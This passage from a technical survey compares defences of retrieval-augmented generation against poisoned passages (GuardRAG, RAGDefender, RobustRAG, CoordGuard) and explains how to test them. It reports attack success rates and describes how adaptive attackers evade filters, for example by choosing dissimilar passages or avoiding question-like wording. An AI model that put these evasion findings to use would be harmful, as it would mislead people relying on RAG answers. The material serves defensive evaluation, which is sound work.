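| InstructRAG | 1.6 | 1,466 |
| GuardRAG | 7.7 | 408 |

GuardRAG used by far the fewest tokens, partly because the passages it discards never reach the reader. It still took 7.7 seconds, nearly five times as long as InstructRAG, and the paper doesn't identify which step was slow. The comparison also lacks an undefended reader, so it doesn't show how much of that time the defence added.

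The next table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4o when all the methods received the same ten passages, three or five of them from PoisonedRAG:

| Defence | Natural Questions, three planted | Natural Questions, five planted | HotpotQA, three planted | HotpotQA, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 24% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14% | 37% | 16% | 46% |
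| GuardRAG | 0% | 0% | 6% | 8% |

RobustRAG gave GPT-4o almost no protection against three planted passages, probably because many questions had too few genuine passages containing the answer to outvote them. With the weaker Llama-2-13B, it lowered the rate on Natural Questions from 68% to 30%, but GuardRAG lowered it to 4%.

GuardRAG is less effective against an attacker who knows its filter. Jiao and colleagues had such an attacker write fifteen passages and use feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five least alike. The attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence. A simpler attack, which split the five passages into sets of three and two, succeeded only 6% of the time. But GuardRAG removed 99% of the planted passages in that test, and it discards only one group per question, so it must nearly always have put both sets in the same group. The test therefore doesn't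 show how well GuardRAG works when the two sets fall into different groups.

GuardRAG's main weakness follows from its minimum group size of three. One or two planted passages can't form a group by themselves, so the filter keeps them unless it groups them with clean passages, in which case it may discard the clean ones too. The filter therefore can't detect CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when few poisoned passages are retrieved.

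Honest passages that agree can also look like a coordinated attack. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to clean retrieval results, GuardRAG discarded more than a third of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In one attack, five planted passages placed Macungie, Pennsylvania, in Montgomery County, and four honest ones correctly placed it in Lehigh County. GuardRAG grouped all nine together and discarded them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory.

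RAGDefender estimates how many passages are poisoned, then removes that many, starting with those that most often appear in highly similar pairs. For questions that need a single fact, it divides the passages into two clusters and picks out the five most distinctive words. If most passages contain more than half of these words, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise it is the size of the smaller one. For multi-hop questions, RAGDefender bases the estimate on each passage's average similarity to the others.

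In tests, the filter withstood far more poisoning than voting did. With twenty planted passages and five others on Natural Questions, it reduced the attack success rate for Gemini from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG reduced it only to 69%. Attackers who varied their wording to avoid detection succeeded at most 15% of the time on MS-MARCO. But the filter's effectiveness depends on the rest of the system. In BlendedRAG, which combines several search methods, when planted passages outnumbered the others six to one, the filter reduced the attack success rate only from 90% to 62%.

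RAGDefender's reported advantage over RobustRAG in time and cost is less certain. Kim, Lee and Koo give an average of 0.77 seconds for RAGDefender and 9.6 for RobustRAG. RAGDefender's time stays between 0.76 and 0.78 seconds across all six answering models, so it probably covers only the filter, while RobustRAG's time includes the model calls. They also report that RobustRAG cost $59 with GPT-4o, "per iteration" according to the table's caption but over 100 inferences according to the text. The text is more plausible, but even 59 cents a question is hard to reconcile with the 1,476 tokens that Jiao and colleagues counted, because it would imply a price of about $400 per million tokens. RAGDefender is certainly cheaper, as it needs no GPU and no extra model calls, but these figures don't establish by how much.

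Kim, Lee and Koo state that RAGDefender has no formal guarantee and can be inconsistent with more than ten retrieved passages. The filter lowered clean accuracy by at most 2% on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but the loss may be greater on other data. Each test question came with one passage containing the answer and several that were only loosely related, so the honest passages had little in common. If ten honest passages all describe basketball courts in similar words, the filter could classify the larger cluster as poison and remove most of the evidence.

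Both filters work best against many similar planted passages, which would win a vote, while a vote can handle the one or two that GuardRAG does not remove. Running a filter first and then dividing the remaining passages among readers would cover both cases, and each discarded passage could save a call. Neither paper tests this combination. The filters remove passages because they agree with one another, so they could also remove the agreeing passages that the correct answer needs to win the vote.

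## Testing the ensemble

Published results are a poor guide to how a particular ensemble will perform. Quan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3% against RobustRAG in one test, while *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 74% in another. A designer therefore has to test the ensemble on the system that will run it, especially if it combines a filter with divided readers.

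### Choosing the questions

The test questions should resemble those that users will ask. Each needs a known correct answer and a false answer that the attacker tries to make the ensemble give. Some should concern facts that the models can't have learned in training. Otherwise the models can answer from memory, and a defence that throws away the retrieved evidence will seem not to reduce accuracy.

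Jung and colleagues showed how misleading this can be with TrustRAG, a filter that discards clusters of similar passages and has the model check the rest against its own knowledge. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, an old public question set, and on NeoQA, whose questions concern invented news events. These are the clean accuracies:

| Evidence given to the model | HotpotQA | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|
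| No passages | 37.2% | 3.3% |
| All retrieved passages | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| TrustRAG | 43.7% | 5.8% |

On HotpotQA, the filter lowered accuracy by about five points, which many designers would accept. On NeoQA, it discarded 91% of the passages, and the model did little better than with no documents. Running the model once without passages, as in the top row, shows how much of its accuracy depends on retrieval.

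Testers also need to check how often the system gives the attacker's false answer without an attack. Zhang and colleagues excluded any question on which the unattacked system gave that answer. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027), an undefended reader gave the attacker's answer on 6.4% of questions when no planted passage was present. Without this baseline, a designer would blame the attack for those errors.

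### Accuracy without an attack

Before adding any poisoned passages, the designer measures how accurate each candidate model is when it reads all the passages on its own. The most accurate model is the baseline, and the ensemble has to justify replacing it. The ensemble then answers the same questions, still without poison.

Quan and colleagues made this comparison for RobustRAG, using ten retrieved passages and 100 questions from each set. Each cell gives the clean accuracy of one reader, followed by that of RobustRAG with the same model:

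| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% → 64% | 73% → 57% | 82% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 67% | 76% → 55% | 86% → 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 63% | 71% → 55% | 77% → 76% |

Scores fell most on HotpotQA, by 16 to 21 points, as expected, since its questions need facts from several passages and each reader sees only one. On MS-MARCO, scores fell slightly for two of the models and rose for Mistral-7B.

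These losses matter because most questions aren't under attack. With one planted passage per Natural Questions item, Llama-3.1-8B alone was right on 56% of the questions and RobustRAG on 68%. If attackers target a share q of all questions, RobustRAG gives more correct answers overall only when

$$0.67(1-q) + 0.68q > 0.78(1-q) + 0.56q,$$

which requires q to exceed about 0.48. So an operator who cared only about the number of correct answers would use the single reader unless nearly half of the questions were under attack.

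RobustRAG reduced the share of attacked questions answered with the attacker's chosen falsehood from 38% to 6%. Such answers may do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If attackers target 1% of 10,000 questions, the defence prevents about 32 planted answers but loses about 1,080 correct ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but is hard to justify for questions about basketball courts. The estimate is rough because each accuracy figure comes from only 100 questions.

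### Raising the poison fraction

Next, the designer bypasses the retriever and assembles the passages by hand, so the number of planted ones is known. With ten passages, the test runs from none planted to all ten. Each planted passage replaces a clean one, and the questions stay the same. When all the passages are planted, no clean evidence remains, so correct answers must come from the models' memory or from planted passages that happen to mention the truth.

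Li and colleagues did this with a single undefended reader and five passages per question. They also sorted the results of their main test of voting by the number of planted passages that had reached the top five:

| Poisoned passages among five | One reader, attack success | Vote, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the single reader answered the same questions at every level, while the questions in the voting column differ from row to row. But voting clearly helped against one planted passage and hardly at all against two, even though the clean passages still outnumbered the planted ones. An average over all the rows would have hidden this change. Li and colleagues point out that two agreeing planted passages can form the largest group if the clean passages are noisy or inconsistent.

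A second run should use the real retriever, because the controlled test doesn't show how often each number of planted passages gets through. The two runs fit together as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \sum_m P(m)\,A(m),$$

where P(m) is the share of attacked questions for which the retriever returns m planted passages, and A(m) is the attack success rate on those questions.

The retrieval setup can change P(m) greatly. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues added three planted passages directly to a shortlist of 50 candidates. At least one reached the top five for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%. When they put the passages in the full collection instead, the figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

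Among questions where some poison reached the readers, the undefended attack success rate fell only from 57.6% to 51.3%. Over all attacked questions, it fell from 54.7% to roughly 40%. The designer should report both rates, because the first describes the readers and the second also includes the retriever's protection.

### What to record

For every question, the designer should save the passages each reader received, which of them were planted, the reader's full answer, and the group to which the system assigned that answer. The designer should also save the vote count and the final output, which can be classed as correct, the attacker's answer, a different wrong answer, or an abstention.

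The classes must not overlap. Li and colleagues searched each output for the correct answer and the false one, so an output that mentioned both counted both as correct and as a successful attack. For example, "4,700 square feet, though one page says 5,000" would count twice.

The attack success rate alone can make a defence look more useful than it is. Li and colleagues' filter, CoordGuard, discards the most tightly related group of passages on the question. It reduced the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But when the undefended reader had given the attacker's answer, adding CoordGuard produced the correct answer on only 21% of questions and a different wrong answer on 61%.

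The designer can find where the system failed by checking the readers' individual answers. The first step is to count the questions on which more than half of the readers gave the attacker's answer. On those questions, the readers or their passages were at fault. If more readers gave the correct answer than any other and the attacker still won, the fault lies in how the answers were grouped or counted. If the attacker won with only two or three votes because everyone else abstained, the threshold was too low. The designer can also count how often readers with no planted passage gave the attacker's answer. In a divided-evidence ensemble that should be rare, and a high count suggests a badly chosen false answer or planted passages that the designer failed to mark.

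A language model can do the scoring if people check a sample. Jung and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of attack success with the majority view of three human annotators on 100 questions. Across seven defences, the model agreed with the majority 93% of the time on average, with a low of 89%. The average attack success rates differed by only one percentage point because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

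### One reader with the same passages and filters

To isolate the ensemble's effect, the designer also tests a single reader on the same filtered passages. Suppose an undefended reader gives the attacker's answer on 60% of questions, and a filter followed by an ensemble reduces that to 10%. If the filter and a single reader also reach 10%, the additional readers did not lower the rate. The test of the three-vendor panel did not include this comparison.

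The single reader should be the best model in the ensemble and have access to as many passages as the whole ensemble. If possible, the designer also tests that model by itself as a divided-evidence ensemble, to separate the benefit of dividing the passages from the benefit of adding models.

A filter needs a similar control, since deleting passages at random also removes some poison. In a test by Li and colleagues, removing passages at random left the attack success rate at about 47%, while removing the same number from suspicious groups lowered it to between 13% and 18%.

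### How many questions are enough

If the attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of n test questions, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96. This version, the Wilson interval, still works when the number of successes is small. For a measured rate of 20%, it gives:

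| Questions | Successful attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

With ten questions, the result fits both a system that nearly always resists the attack and one that fails half the time. Even if no attack succeeds in ten questions, the true success rate could be as high as 28%, compared with about 4% if none succeeds in a hundred.

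Most of the studies described so far used 100 questions per set. Jung and colleagues judged this too few for a reliable evaluation and used 1,000. Running the same 100 questions ten times is not a substitute for testing 1,000 different ones.

Comparing two systems takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Let b be the number of questions on which only the single reader gives the attacker's answer, and c the number on which only the ensemble does. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of

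$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the attack fools the single reader on 30 of 100 questions and the ensemble on 20. If b is 14 and c is 4, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the ten-point improvement is probably real. If b is 25 and c is 15, the standard error is 6.2 points, and chance could explain the improvement. We can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, which is another reason to keep the answer to every question.

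### What other teams found

Several teams have tested RobustRAG while evaluating their own attacks or defences. These are their attack success rates for PoisonedRAG or, in the last row, a new attack of the same kind:

| Tested by | Question set and model | Poisoned passages | One reader | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 10 | 38% | 6% |
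| Quan and colleagues | Natural Questions, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 of 10 | 39% | 18% |
| Quan and colleagues | HotpotQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 of 10 | 61% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | Nearly all of 5 | 62% | 31% |
| Li and colleagues | Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 to 3 of 5 | 57.6% | 51.2% |

The defence nearly eliminates the attack in the first row and barely affects it in the last, but most of this gap comes from differences in the models and the number of planted passages. Replacing Llama with Qwen raises the first row's 6% to 18%. The last row's 51.2% is an average over different numbers of planted passages, and the rate was 22.8% when only one got through. With similar models and one planted passage, the two teams therefore found rates of 18% and 22.8%, even though one had ten passages per question and the other had five.

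The protocols differed in other ways too. Without a defense, the reader's accuracy on clean questions was 69% in the test by Quan's team with Qwen and 32.8% in the test by Li's, so Li's test probably had much weaker honest evidence, stricter scoring or both. Voting lowered clean accuracy in Li's test to 21.6%, which left few correct majorities for an attacker to overturn.

Li and colleagues report the same results for ReliabilityRAG as for RobustRAG, because their short-answer setup reduced both methods to choosing the largest group of matching answers. Their figures are good evidence about a plain vote among readers given one passage each, but weaker evidence about RobustRAG's keyword count or ReliabilityRAG's final reading of the selected passages.

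The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 question sets. In its test of RobustRAG, almost every retrieved passage was poisoned, yet RobustRAG halved the attack success rate and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 43%. Abstentions and wrong answers other than the attacker's together rose from 11% to 26%. The model had probably learned many of the correct answers in training, and RobustRAG's final prompt, which contains keywords but no passages, gave it an opportunity to use them.

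The benchmark also includes attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 11%, but that of another only from 85% to 53%. An ensemble that passes every test for false answers may still be easy to manipulate into refusing.

### Recent commercial models

The attack in *CamoDocs* aims to evade filters. Jung and colleagues tested it and several older attacks against seven defences, two of which isolate the passages. One of these gives each passage to a separate reader and takes a majority vote, and the other is RobustRAG with keywords. The system retrieved five passages per question from HotpotQA. These are the attack success rates for two commercial models:

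| Attack | Planted per question | GPT-5.4-mini, vote | GPT-5.4-mini, RobustRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5, vote | Claude Haiku 4.5, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 60.4% | 52.4% | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 69.4% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 56.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 25.9% | 61.5% |

With ten planted passages competing for five places, the attacker usually gets a majority. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply in that case, and using a newer model doesn't restore it. Averaged over all seven defences, CamoDocs succeeded on 61.8% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

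The table doesn't include an undefended reader, but one of the filters hardly ever catches CamoDocs, and with that filter the attack succeeded 75.5% and 72.2% of the time. If those figures are close to the undefended rates, the plain vote lowered the attack's success rate by six to nine percentage points.

CorruptRAG plants only one passage, which voting should handle, and the plain vote did fairly well. RobustRAG did much worse, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the least effective of the seven defences against this attack. Its keyword threshold may be the reason. At the default setting, RobustRAG keeps a keyword even if only one reader out of five gives it. If the researchers used that setting, RobustRAG wasn't filtering out minority answers at all.

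The retriever also affected the attack success rate. With Llama-3.1-8B and CamoDocs, replacing the Contriever retriever with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 lowered the rate from 59.2% to 27.6% for the plain vote and from 53.1% to 34.9% for RobustRAG. The readers and the rules for combining their answers were the same, so a designer who changes the retriever has to repeat the test.

### Repeating the test with an adaptive attacker

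The passages released with published attacks often come close to repeating the user's question, a feature unrelated to their being false. Jung and colleagues built a simple filter that discards such passages. Under this filter, PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection attack each succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and question set. CamoDocs passages lack this feature, and the attack still succeeded on 75.5% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini. If such a crude filter defeats every attack in a test, the test is too easy. The entry filter that protected the three-vendor panel failed against an adaptive attacker for a similar reason.

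For a voting ensemble, the test attacker should know how the system groups passages, how many readers it uses, how it matches answers and how many votes it requires. The attacker should also be allowed to try to make the system refuse to answer. The test should include older attacks too, because changes that help an attack evade one defence can weaken it against another. For example, against a plain vote with Qwen3-8B on MS-MARCO, CamoDocs succeeded on 22% of questions and the older PoisonedRAG on 56%.

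The single reader must also be tested on the new passages. Li and colleagues found that when an attacker adapted to both CoordGuard and the reader, attack success rose from 59% to 74% without a defence and reached about 23% with CoordGuard. Comparing the 23% with the old 59% instead of the 74% would understate CoordGuard's benefit.

The quality of the planted text also matters, because a defence tested only on weaker passages would seem better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items when one model wrote the passages and 84% when a stronger model wrote them, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader both times.

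### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that works on one question set can fail on another. For example, the rule requiring three matching votes suits only a collection that often repeats the answer. The designer should therefore choose every threshold on a separate set of questions before the final test and not change it afterward.

Sometimes no setting of a filter's threshold preserves clean accuracy. On NeoQA, Jung and colleagues tried ten values of TrustRAG's similarity threshold, from 0.10 to 0.99. Clean accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, compared with 29.1% without the filter.

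CoordGuard can run with a threshold so that it removes passages only when they look unusually coordinated. Li and colleagues set this threshold using unattacked questions. A version meant to act on 10% of unattacked questions acted on 9.6%, but the calibration and test questions both came from Natural Questions. The researchers recommend recalibrating after any change to the retriever, the encoder, the collection or the number of passages.

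Reporting results at several settings also helps. One version of CoordGuard had 31.5% clean accuracy and 33.1% attack success, while another had 19.2% clean accuracy and 16.7% attack success. Reporting only the second version's attack success rate would hide the drop in clean accuracy.

### Tracing a bad result to its cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers agree strongly on wrong answers | They share planted passages, or poison has reached most groups | The number of readers that received poison |
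| The vote is worse than its best member | Weaker readers outvote the best one | Each reader's own failure rate, and the result without the weakest |
| Accuracy falls without any attack | Readers lack the passages they need, or a filter removes honest ones | Larger groups, and the same ensemble without the filter |
| The attacker wins although more readers gave the correct answer | The system counted different wordings as different answers | The groups, by hand |
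| The attacker wins with one or two votes | Most readers abstained, and the threshold ignored them | The number of votes required, out of all readers |
| Few attacks succeed, but few answers are correct | The system abstains or gives other wrong answers | All four classes of output |
| The attacker's answer appears without any poison | The false answer is a common mistake | The results at a poison fraction of zero |
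| Correct answers survive when every passage is poisoned | The model is answering from memory | Accuracy with no passages, and questions about facts it can't know |
| The defence stops published attacks but not new ones | A filter relies on a feature of the released passages | A crude filter for that feature, and an adaptive attack |
| Results are good on a public question set and poor on the system's own | The thresholds don't suit the new collection, or it has fewer passages with the answer | Recalibration, and the number of useful passages per question |
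| Two test runs rank the systems differently | The test has too few questions | The confidence interval, and the questions on which the systems differ |
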